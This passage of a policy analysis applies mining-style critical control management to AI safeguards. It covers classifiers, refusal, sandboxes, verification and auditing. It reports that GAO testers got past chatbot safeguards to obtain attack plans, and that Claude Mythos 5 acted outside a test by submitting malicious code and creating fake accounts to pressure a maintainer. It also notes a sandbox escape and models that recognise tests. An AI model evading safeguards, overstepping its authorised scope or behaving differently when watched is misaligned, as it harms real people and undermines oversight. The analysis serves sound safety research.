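Some foreseeable harms don't fit the method. If a model's bad advice led to 100 deaths in 100 separate incidents, those deaths would not meet SB 53's threshold, which applies to a single incident. For some risks, Chin found it hard to name an event at all. Carbon emissions from data centres cause damage continuously, and almost anything could set off a war between countries racing to build AI. For gradual loss of control, Chin's event is "AI displaces human labour", which would take years and which many people would welcome at first.

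Mine operators apply CCM to one slow harm, lung disease from diesel exhaust. They can do so because they can measure exposure against a limit and they know who is breathing the air. There is no agreed safe limit for how much a model may influence what people believe.

A company could cover part of that problem by defining a narrower event, such as "a customer uses the model to run a covert campaign to influence a national election". It could investigate suspected cases and count them. The narrower event would not cover a model that nudged millions of people's opinions in ordinary conversations. For mass unemployment or an arms race, most of the possible controls belong to governments, so an AI company's bowtie would contain very few controls that the company could check.

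## Which AI safeguards would qualify as critical controls?

Lists of AI safeguards are even longer than the one East Coast Coal's working group drew up for fire and explosion. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collects 831 measures from 13 documents. The largest groups are testing and auditing (127 measures) and risk management (125). Few in either group would pass the mining test for a control, so applying it would probably remove more than a quarter of the list before anyone had to judge how well a safeguard works.

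AI researchers define safeguards more loosely than the mining industry defines controls. The MIT team counted any action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, and Gipiškis and colleagues also include measures that only identify one. Many of the 831 measures are listed without the risk they address. ICMM wants each control to be specific to preventing or mitigating an event, and it is hard to say how well a safeguard must work without knowing what it has to stop.

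### Applying the mining test

| Safeguard | Is it a control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | No | It measures what a model can do and leaves the model unchanged |
| Red teaming | No | It finds weaknesses that somebody else has to fix |
| Model card (a published description of a model's uses, limits and test results) | No | It informs people |
| Usage policy or frontier safety framework | No | It describes what people should do |
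| Monitoring | Only together with an intervention | Detecting misuse does not stop it |
| Input and output classifiers | Yes | They block dangerous requests and replies |
| Access restrictions | Yes | They keep some people away from some capabilities |
| Account suspension | Yes | It stops a user from getting more help |
| Weight security | Yes, one measure at a time | Each measure makes it harder to copy the model |
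| Removal of dangerous training data | Yes | It keeps the model from learning something harmful |
| Trained refusal | Yes, but its performance is hard to specify | It stops some dangerous replies |

Holding back a model that fails a capability evaluation is a control. The company uses the evaluation to decide when to apply that control, but the evaluation, like a gas reading, makes nothing safer by itself. A methane sensor that automatically cuts the power is a control because the reading leads to an action.

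Drawing on safety standards, Ziosi and colleagues similarly note that documentation does not reduce risk directly and that monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation. The value of monitoring depends on whether a warning reliably leads to a response such as human review or restricted access. A company should therefore put "detect and suspend" on its bowtie diagram rather than "monitoring".

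"Weight security" is too broad to be a critical control, just as "ventilation system" is too broad in a mine. A company could specify and check narrower measures, such as a limit on how much data can leave its servers or a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights.

Classifiers are programs that score a request or reply for signs of misuse, so that the system can block it. The Frontier Model Forum describes several kinds. A company can instruct an ordinary language model to do the scoring, which is easy to set up but slow and expensive at scale. It can train a specialized model, which takes longer to develop but can check a reply as the main model writes it. It can also use a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal calculations. Probes are fast and cost little to run, but engineers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the main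 model.

### Trained refusal

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests by giving them examples of good refusals and rewarding replies that people or other models prefer. A refusal directly prevents the model from helping, so it passes most of the mining test, but it is hard to specify how well refusals must work.

A company can measure how often a model refuses a fixed set of requests, but that rate is a poor guide to how the model handles jailbreaks, which are requests reworded to get around its training. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. The Frontier Model Forum adds that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo refusal, because refusal training changes the model's behaviour but not its underlying abilities.

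Refusal is also hard to place on the mining scale of control strength. It works automatically, like an engineered control, but it depends on the model's judgement of each request. That makes it more like the people-based controls that are rated too weak for a material unwanted event.

There is still a good argument for calling refusal a critical control. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests. If the model refuses most of those, far fewer than 5% succeed, but without refusal the full 5% would. Losing refusal would therefore increase the risk significantly even with the classifier still working, which meets ICMM's definition of a critical control.

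On balance, though, a company should probably list refusal as a control but not a critical one. Nobody can clearly specify how well it must perform against attacks that don't exist yet, and repairing it means retraining the model, which can make the model refuse legitimate medical questions. The company should set the standard for its classifiers as if the model would comply with every request. People may neglect controls that are not on the critical list, so the company should still test refusal before each release.

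### A bowtie for weapons misuse

In this bowtie, the event is a deployed model giving a malicious user decisive help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bowtie covers a model that the company runs on its own servers and whose weights it keeps secret.

| Cause | Preventive controls |
|---|---|
| A user asks for help directly | Removal of training data; trained refusal; classifiers |
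| A user disguises the request | Removal of training data; trained refusal; classifiers; account review and suspension |
| A user spreads the work over many harmless-looking requests or several accounts | Removal of training data; account review and suspension |
| An approved researcher misuses a version with fewer restrictions, or somebody takes over the researcher's account | Vetting and secure login; account review and suspension |
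| A customer retrains the model and weakens its refusals | Removal of training data; screening of the customer's data; classifiers |

An engineer switching off a classifier is not on the list because ICMM's definition of a cause excludes the failure of a control. The classifier's specification should cover that problem instead.

The three consequences to mitigate are that the user may get more help, attempt an attack, and hurt people.

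| Control | Side | Critical? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Preventive | Yes | They deal with three causes, and the company can measure and repair them without retraining the main model |
| Account review and suspension | Both | Yes | Classifiers often miss work spread over many requests, and suspension limits how often a user can try |
| Vetting and secure login for approved researchers | Preventive | Yes | These users have fewer restrictions by design, so there is less to back this control up |
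| Weight security | Preventive | Yes, but managed in the bowtie for weight theft | A thief could run the model without any of the hosted controls |
| Removal of dangerous training data | Preventive | Only if tests show a large effect | It could deal with almost every cause, but it often leaves much of the capability in place |
| Trained refusal | Preventive | No | Its performance against new attacks is hard to specify |
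| Screening of customers' retraining data | Preventive | No | Classifiers still check what the retrained model writes |
| Warning the authorities | Mitigating | Yes | It is the main thing the company can do about an attack once the user has the information |
| Screening of DNA orders | Mitigating | Not for this company | It could stop an attack, but the suppliers of DNA run it |
| Disease surveillance, protective equipment and treatment | Mitigating | Not for this company | Governments and hospitals run these |

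The company ends up with five critical controls, one of which it manages elsewhere. Others could reasonably choose differently. For example, a company that didn't offer a less restricted version would not need vetting.

"Warning the authorities" has to be more specific than an incident response plan. It could mean that a named manager gives the account records to a named police contact within, say, two hours of confirming a serious case. The company can then rehearse and time this.

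Other organisations run the most useful mitigating controls. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes controls on equipment and reagents among the layers of defence against AI risks. A supplier can still refuse to ship a dangerous order after someone has jailbroken an AI model. But the AI company can't verify these controls, so it should not relax its own on the assumption that they work. It could support them with money, research and early warnings, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests.

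### A control sheet for the classifier

The sheet below follows ICMM's format for the enclosed cab on mining vehicles. All of the numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the specification | What it contains for the misuse classifier |
|---|---|
| Objective | Stop the model from giving users decisive help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Performance standard | Checks 100% of requests and replies; blocks at least 95% of a secret set of dangerous test requests, including disguised ones and ones in several languages; blocks no more than 0.5% of legitimate science requests; if the classifier stops responding, an alarm sounds and the model stops answering |
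| Supporting work | Specialists write new test requests every month; engineers retrain the classifier when someone finds a new attack; two managers approve any change to its settings and any customer's exemption |
| Verification | Every week, testers send 200 of the secret requests through the live system; every day, software compares the number of replies sent with the number checked; every month, outside specialists attack the classifier and reviewers read a sample of the conversations it allowed |
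| Target | Every check meets the standard, or engineers fix the fault within 24 hours |
| Stop trigger | The classifier blocks fewer than 90% of a week's test requests; or any replies go out unchecked for more than 15 minutes; or reviewers confirm that the model gave one user decisive help |
| Response to the trigger | The model stops answering questions in the affected subject, or the company takes it offline if it can't isolate the subject, until the classifier meets its standard again |
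| Owner of the event | The executive in charge of the product, who has the authority to take the model offline |
| Owner of the critical control | The manager of the engineers who run the model |
| Owner of the check | A testing manager who does not report to the owner of the control |

The cab's target was that every inspection is satisfactory or leads to a repair. Part of the classifier's standard can be just as strict, because the company can ensure that the classifier checks every reply. But no classifier catches everything, so the company also has to set a numerical limit on how much it may miss. The secret requests can reveal when a classifier is running normally but failing to recognise something dangerous. An ordinary alarm would miss this, though it can go off when the classifier stops running.

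The limit on blocking legitimate requests is meant to prevent control drift. If the model gets a million legitimate science questions a day, a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.5% of them turns away 5,000. If there were also ten dangerous requests a day, only about one in 500 blocked requests would be dangerous, and most of the people complaining would have done nothing wrong. Employees would face constant pressure to loosen the settings or exempt important customers, and each exemption would seem reasonable. Human reviewers couldn't keep up with that volume, so the blocking has to be automatic.

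The trigger is more reliable with more test requests. With 200 requests a week, a classifier that really blocks 95% would fall below the 90% trigger by chance about once in 17 years. One that had slipped to 85% would set off the trigger in about 97% of weeks. With only 20 requests a week, the 95% classifier would cause a false alarm about one week in 13, and managers would soon learn to ignore the trigger.

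Taking a popular model offline would cost a lot of money, so the owner of the event has to be senior enough to do it.

### When controls fail together

The *International AI Safety Report* recommends several independent, overlapping layers of defence, so that if one fails the others still work. How much this helps depends on how independent the layers actually are.

Suppose two controls each fail 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each control's failures come from a cause that defeats both. If *p* is the chance that one control fails and *β* is the share of failures with a common cause:

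Chance that both fail ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

A common cause disables both controls 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the time, and their other failures coincide by chance 0.045 × 0.045 ≈ 0.2% of the time. Both controls therefore fail about 0.7% of the time, nearly three times as often as if they were independent.

The difference is much larger with more controls, if the common cause defeats all of them.

| Number of controls | All fail together, if independent | All fail together, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
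|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

Adding a fourth control of the same kind would barely reduce the chance of total failure, which can't fall below the 0.5% chance of the common cause. A company that assumed the controls fail independently would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 800.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that ten techniques whose failures are perfectly correlated protect no better than one. It recommends that researchers often favour a technique that fails in different ways from the others, even if it fails more frequently. For example, if the company replaces one of its two controls with another that fails 10% of the time but shares no causes of failure with the remaining one, both fail together 0.5% of the time, down from 0.7%.

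AI safeguards often share causes of failure because companies build them from similar models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a classifier may be another copy of the model it guards. If that model misses a dangerous request because of unfamiliar jargon, the copy will probably miss it too. Ziosi and colleagues cite several studies in which language models were less safe in languages with little training data. A classifier trained on similar text would tend to be weak in the same languages. Tests can have the same gaps if a developer uses a similar model to write the test requests, because that model may leave out the ones the classifier would miss.

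*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this argument about software that AI models write, defend and test. When all the models come from the same source, the one that writes the software can introduce a flaw that the others are poorly equipped to notice. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models like themselves. If so, better models could make each safeguard more reliable but less independent of the others.

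Some common causes are management decisions, unrelated to how the models work. A manager could exempt a large customer from both the classifier and account review, or a company rushing to match a rival's release could cut the testing of every safeguard at once. The dissenting member of East Coast Coal's working group was worried about this kind of cause.

A company can estimate the overlap by sending the same requests to each control separately. Suppose that out of 1,000 dangerous requests, 50 get past the model's refusal and 50 get past the classifier. If the two controls failed independently, two or three requests should get past both. Seven would be about what the formula gives when a tenth of the failures share a cause.

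Even this is optimistic, since attackers don't choose their requests at random but try different ones and keep what works. If each try has a separate 0.7% chance of getting past both controls, someone who tries 100 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. If the company suspends the account after five tries, the chance is about 3.5%. Suspension is a good third control because it uses the account's history and doesn't rely only on recognising a single cleverly worded request, though it does much less against someone who can easily open new accounts.

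### Removing the hazard from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard at its source, because less then depends on the other controls. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to "inherently safe design", which comes first in the usual order for reducing risk.

A Chinese company, Moonshot AI, tried it in October 2026 with a model called Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related data from its training text and practice tasks but kept general coding tasks. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company measured the effect by giving the model the source code of programs such as the Linux kernel, along with a hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model had three attempts at each task to exploit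 the flaw and run code of its choice.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results with and without the safeguard, a comparison developers rarely publish. Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model could not solve, from 9.5% to 19%. But further training had raised the score by 57 points, and removing the data prevented only about a sixth of that increase.

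So data removal counts as a control here, but a weak one. Methane can explode when it makes up roughly 5% to 15% of the air. Ventilation that lowered it from 10% to 9% would remove some of the hazard, but the methane could still explode. Hacking ability may not have such a clear threshold, but a model that solves four out of five of these tasks still needs other controls.

Moonshot's aim was less ambitious. According to AsiaOne, the company said when it introduced the model that it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The removal made a difference by that standard, because K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's open model and would otherwise have scored higher. But comparing a model with rivals' models in this way can lead to risk creep. Under CCM, Moonshot would instead decide how much hacking ability is too much for a model with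 no other controls.

The score also doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro could break into any well-defended program four times out of five. British and American government institutes tested the earlier K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks involving the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. K3 had solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's own test, so Moonshot's tasks are probably easier.

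A few things probably limited what the removal achieved. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the company could not remove what K3 had already learned. Writing an exploit also draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models can develop dangerous abilities by combining harmless pieces of training data.

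Data removal may work better in biology. Ziosi and colleagues describe emerging evidence that it can robustly prevent models from acquiring knowledge in complex areas of science, but not simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Removing data has a drawback in either field. Moonshot points out that organisations can use an open model to find and fix flaws in their own software, so removing hacking skills makes the model less useful to defenders.

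### Controls that depend on hosting

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it on their own computers. This removes most of the critical controls in the bowtie above. Someone running the model privately can leave out the classifiers and has no account for Moonshot to review or suspend. Vetting and weight security no longer have a purpose. Moonshot would not see the misuse, so it could not report it to the police.

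Releasing a model's weights also removes the stop trigger. If Moonshot finds a serious problem, it can change the version on its own servers, but it cannot recall or repair the copies that other people have. The company therefore has to find and fix weak controls before release, and its last critical control is the decision whether to publish.

The safeguards inside the weights remain, but people who have the weights can alter those safeguards. A user could weaken refusal with further training, or teach the model the material that Moonshot removed. Ziosi and colleagues report that "unlearning", which suppresses dangerous knowledge after training, works in most situations, but that determined users can bring the knowledge back. K3's safeguards were weak to begin with. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that they did not stop the model from helping the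 government testers with exploits and attacks.

Hosting also affects how to interpret test scores. The testers turned off the hosted safeguards on the American models they compared with K3, though the public versions have them on. The American models' scores therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could get from them, while K3's score is close to what anyone who downloads it could get.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether somebody can misuse an AI system for an attack depends on which safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. This is largely true of hosted models, but with an open-weight model it also depends on whether each person who downloads it leaves those safeguards on.

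Controls outside the model, such as screening DNA orders and patching software flaws before anyone exploits them, still work after a company publishes its model's weights. Such a company depends on these controls much more than one that hosts its model, but it can verify very few of them.

### Models that act outside their authority

The same test applies to safeguards against a model that exceeds its authority. Like a mine's written procedure, a written instruction to stay within certain limits describes the behaviour people want without making it happen. Training the model to respect those limits may count as a control, but this is as uncertain as it is for trained refusal.

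Limits on what the model can access and do qualify more easily as critical controls. The Frontier Model Forum lists sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, along with restricted permissions, time limits and human approval for risky actions. These limit how much harm the model can do even if other safeguards fail. They also depend less on the model's training, since a model without access to a database can't alter it, whatever behavior it learned in training.

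Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks if people have to give it too often. Someone who must approve hundreds of routine actions a day will probably start approving them without reading them, much as workers fill in repetitive checklists superficially. A company would do better to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, and to block most other actions that the task doesn't need.

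A second model can monitor the first and interrupt it, but if the two are similar, they may make the same mistake about what the first is allowed to do. A permission limit is therefore a better backup than a third model.

Sandboxes can also fail. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from one during a test and found the answers online. "Sandbox" is therefore too broad for a critical control, just as "weight security" is. The company has to specify which systems the model must not be able to reach, and have someone check the barrier to each one before the model starts work.

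## Can AI safeguards be verified in real use?

Checking a safeguard before the model starts work can show that it is in place, but not that it will hold against a determined attacker or that anyone would notice if it stopped working a month later. An AI company needs to check four things about a safeguard.

| Check | How a mine does it | How an AI company could do it for a misuse classifier | Easier to automate than in a mine? |
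|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard exists | Someone looks for the sprays on the shearer | An engineer finds the classifier in the running system | Yes, though this is easy in a mine too |
| It is on for all relevant traffic | Supervisors inspect each machine before each shift | Software compares the number of replies sent with the number checked | Yes, much easier |
| It meets its standard under attack | Workers compare the picks with a template of acceptable wear | Specialists and software try to get round it | Only for known attacks |
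| People would notice a decline | Managers review inspection records and hold drills | Staff weaken it on purpose for test accounts and time the response | Partly, because people still have to respond |

Passing one of these checks is weak evidence that a safeguard will pass the next. In Selleck and colleagues' study, for example, the competence controls for lifting work were usually in place but seldom effective.

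An AI company's biggest advantage over a mine is in the second check. A mine supervisor sees one machine at a time, whereas software can record whether the classifier scored every reply. But if an engineer launches a product that bypasses the usual servers, both counts in the table may leave it out and still match. The company could take the total from a source the safety team doesn't control, such as billing records. It would have to count employees' use separately, since that isn't billed.

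Checking a safeguard under attack is harder than checking any part of the shearer. Picks wear down in much the same way every week, but attackers look for weaknesses and share what they find. Software can replay every known attack within minutes of a change to the classifier, but inventing new ones still takes skilled people, perhaps with help from other models.

The fourth check has to cover how staff respond to the alarm as well as the alarm itself. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes simulated break-ins by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, at two organisations running critical infrastructure. Security staff at one stopped the intrusion within minutes. Staff at the other received alerts but largely let the attack continue, so a check that only confirmed the alarms went off might have passed both organisations.

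### Covert tests of four chatbots

The nearest thing so far to an outside field check of AI safeguards is a test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. In spring 2026, GAO staff secretly tested the four most-used chatbots (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini). GAO's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November.

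Investigators worked with experts to choose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and a physical attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and replaced the platforms' names with letters, so readers can't tell which company's product produced each result. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

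| Platform | Method it suggested | Place | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bomb in a vehicle | A specific hotel | Exact date and time |
| B | Bomb in a vehicle | A specific convention centre | Exact date and time |
| C | Drone attack on the grid | Specific substations | None |
| D | Firearms attack on the grid | Specific substations | A season |

Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce a plan. Safeguards activated on all four, but investigators got past them with techniques already in common use. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO concluded that all four plans contained enough information to carry out an attack.

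They also contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that investigators found roads in the wrong place in one case and, in another, high walls that would have made the targets hard to see.

The investigators' success is not very surprising, because GAO had already concluded in *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. The short time they needed is more informative, although GAO warns that it could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

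Investigators tested each platform once, so the tests give only a rough idea of how often such an attempt would succeed. If an attempt had the same chance *q* of succeeding on each platform, the chance of succeeding on all four would be *q*⁴. That is below 5% when *q* is less than about 47%, so the results would be unlikely if the safeguards usually held against this kind of effort. For any single platform, one success in one try rules out only a chance of success below 5%, so the results are not useful for judging which company's safeguards are best.

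One company reviewed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. By its account, about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused, and in the other third the model steered the user towards something less harmful. These groups account for every prompt, but none of them includes the attack plan that GAO obtained. Either the fractions are rough, or the company classed as harmless some answers that GAO found useful. In both cases, a company should measure how many determined people succeed in getting a plan, rather than the share of prompts that a safeguard handles well. Its model could refuse hundreds of an attacker's requests and still provide the plan.

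It is less clear how much the chatbots would have helped a real attacker. GAO says the information was not new, but the chatbots put it together in hours rather than weeks or months. That would save an attacker time, but it doesn't show that the help would be decisive.

GAO's test scenarios also fall outside the four candidate events. A vehicle bomb is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and shooting at a substation doesn't involve breaking into software. The tests therefore don't measure how well companies guard against the weapons that worry them most. California's law doesn't cover these attacks either, even though a bomb could easily kill more than 50 people. The scenarios suggest that the event should be "the model gives decisive help with an attack that could kill more than 50 people", whatever the weapon.

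Anthropic, which makes Claude, did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also objected to comparing the models with one another. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said their products had improved since. Repeating the tests with the same scenarios and time limit would be the obvious way to check.

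### What a clean run of tests can show

Suppose testers send 300 randomly chosen dangerous requests to a classifier and it blocks them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A classifier that misses one request in a hundred would therefore produce a perfect score about one time in twenty, and the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%. For large numbers of tests there is a handy approximation:

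Highest failure rate still plausible ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests without a failure

The illustrative control sheet for the classifier has testers send 200 secret requests a week.

| Tests in a row without a failure | Failure rate still plausible | Time needed at 200 tests a week |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | About two days |
| 300 | 1% | A week and a half |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 weeks |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Nearly three years |

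On that sheet, engineers may retrain the classifier as often as every month, and after each change the earlier test results come from a different classifier. Testers would send fewer than 900 requests to each monthly version, so they could not show a failure rate much below 0.3%. Software could send many more, but the extra requests would help only if someone kept writing ones that differ in ways that matter. Repeating a request a thousand times, even with slight variations, adds very little information.

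At a 1% failure rate, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. This calculation assumes that failures are random, but they usually aren't. Suppose the classifier blocks every request in the test set except the 1% written in one obscure dialect. Its average failure rate is 1%, but for an attacker who knows about the dialect it is close to 100%. More random tests would measure the average more precisely, but they wouldn't make that attacker less likely to succeed.

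A standard based on effort would reflect the real threat more closely. For example, a company could require that a team of skilled outsiders, using any technique, fails to get decisive help in 200 hours. GAO's figure of less than 12 hours is a crude measurement of this kind. The result would still depend on how good the testers were, so the company would need several teams and would need to change them regularly.

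Reading real conversations is another option, but random samples are nearly useless for finding rare misuse. If one harmful reply gets through each day among a million ordinary ones, reviewers who read 1,000 replies a day would find one about every three years. Reviewers have to start with conversations that another check has flagged as suspicious.

### When the model recognises the test

Models can sometimes detect or infer that they are in a test. A model that behaves well only when it infers this will pass tests without being safe, so passing is weaker evidence of safety.

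Suppose a company thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model would pass a certain test 99% of the time. An unsafe one would pass 20% of the time if it did not recognise the test, and always if it did.

| | Unsafe model never recognises the test | Unsafe model recognises it four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| After a pass, chance that the model is safe | 83% | 54% |
| After a failure, chance that the model is unsafe | 99% | 94% |

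If a model recognises that it is being tested, a pass is almost no evidence of how it normally behaves, but a failure is still strong evidence of a problem. Running more tests of the same kind therefore helps less than it seems to. If a model passed 300 tests but recognised 240 of them, only the other 60 are evidence of its normal behaviour, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 1% to 5%.

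The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced a stranger version of this problem in July 2026, after it gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in hacking a simulated network to retrieve a protected piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

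In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found no real-world harm. Nine runs out of 43 is consistent with a true rate between about 10% and 35% in exercises like this one. The rate for ordinary customers could be very different, since they use models with the safeguards on and mostly don't ask for hacking.

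Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise to find out why this happened. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, although the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

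A developer could try to dismiss such results by arguing that the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat the bad behaviour as important evidence. They are right, at least when the model's reasons for thinking nothing was real are as poor as these were. In July the maintainer was real, and a model that mistakes a real target for a fake one can do as much damage as one that disregards the harm.

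Newer models behaved better in these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this came from improved training or from the models recognizing that they were being evaluated. If training is the reason, customers should see the improvement too, but if the models recognized the tests, it might disappear in real use.

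Mine regulators sometimes arrive unannounced, as they did in New South Wales, so that a mine can't tidy up for the inspector. This works because physical faults take time to fix. A manager who sees the inspector arrive can't replace every blunt pick before the inspector gets underground. An AI model can change its behaviour partway through a conversation, as soon as it notices a clue that it is being tested, and there is no physical fault left for an inspector to find.

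A test therefore has to look like ordinary use as well as come without warning. Testers can base their requests on real conversations and send them from ordinary accounts. A test of whether a model would seize control of a power station is much harder to disguise, because nobody can responsibly give the model access to a real one. Internet access makes a test more realistic but also lets the model reach real people, as AISI's exercise showed. AISI has since turned off internet access by default and strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring.

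Controls outside the model mostly avoid the problem of models recognising tests. A permission limit works the same either way, so testing it on a copy of the real system gives a fair result. A classifier that is itself a large language model might recognise some tests, but trained refusal and obedience to instructions are much more vulnerable to this problem. This is another reason to prefer access limits as critical controls.

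### Who should do the checking

An AI company has the logs, staff and access to run most of these checks every day, which no outsider could do. But it also loses money whenever a check leads it to take a model offline. The illustrative control sheet partly addresses this conflict of interest by making the testing manager independent of the manager who runs the classifier, although both work for the same chief executive.

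*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for outside checks. Independent experts would verify companies' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. These auditors would look at the whole company, including models that only its employees use. They would see confidential material, such as training processes and records of management decisions, and interview staff.

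The proposal grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of what outside assessors do today | Recommended as a starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a fuller look at the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
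| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Until the top level becomes feasible, an auditor has to trust some of the information a company provides. Companies sometimes give their overseers bad information, as Chile's mining regulator found at El Teniente.

Another danger, seen in financial auditing, is that the company being audited usually picks and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also want governments to set up a body to audit the auditors, and are looking for ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies' money. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations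 that already evaluate AI models and could gain from more auditing. The proposal is based on experience in other industries, and nobody has yet tested whether audits of this kind make AI models safer.

Outsiders often need permission to begin an assessment. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, and that when developers grant deeper access, they can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. Access can also lapse. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without giving it to the institute, which it had never done before.

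Covert tests like GAO's don't require permission, because anyone can open an account. But the testers can't see whether the classifier was running, which control failed, or whether anyone at the company noticed. They also risk losing their accounts. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith researchers and auditors, provided auditors follow established good practice.

It would make sense to give each check to those best placed to do it. Company software would count the traffic and run known attacks all day. Auditors with inside access would confirm that the counts are complete and secretly weaken a safeguard to see who reacts. Covert testers would try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would, without the company knowing when. Similarly, supervisors, head office and government inspectors at mines already check the same controls in different ways.

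Auditors may still be too slow. GAO ran its tests in the spring and published the results in mid-November, by which time all four companies had changed their products. Brundage and colleagues expect parts of an audit to become misleading within days or weeks. They would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically when a condition no longer holds, such as when the company releases a new model. Automatic monitoring would cover what changes fastest, including settings that drift, and people would periodically review what changes more slowly, such as management.

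That works well for changes that software can detect. It helps less with the shortage of people, since testing a new model may require experts to devise new kinds of attack. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the supply of auditors without lowering quality among the most urgent problems, along with the danger that auditing becomes a box-ticking exercise. This has often happened with mining companies' own checks.

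### Repeated public measurement

A less ambitious approach is to run the same tests on every new model and publish the results. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which does this. It covers 17 sets of tests and has reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident, and draws its attacks from public competitions.

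Two of the tests measure the chance that someone seeking help with chemical or biological weapons gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. For chemical weapons, it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, and nobody suspended the account, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 49 on GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards held better, but without account suspension neither model's safeguards would stop a patient attacker.

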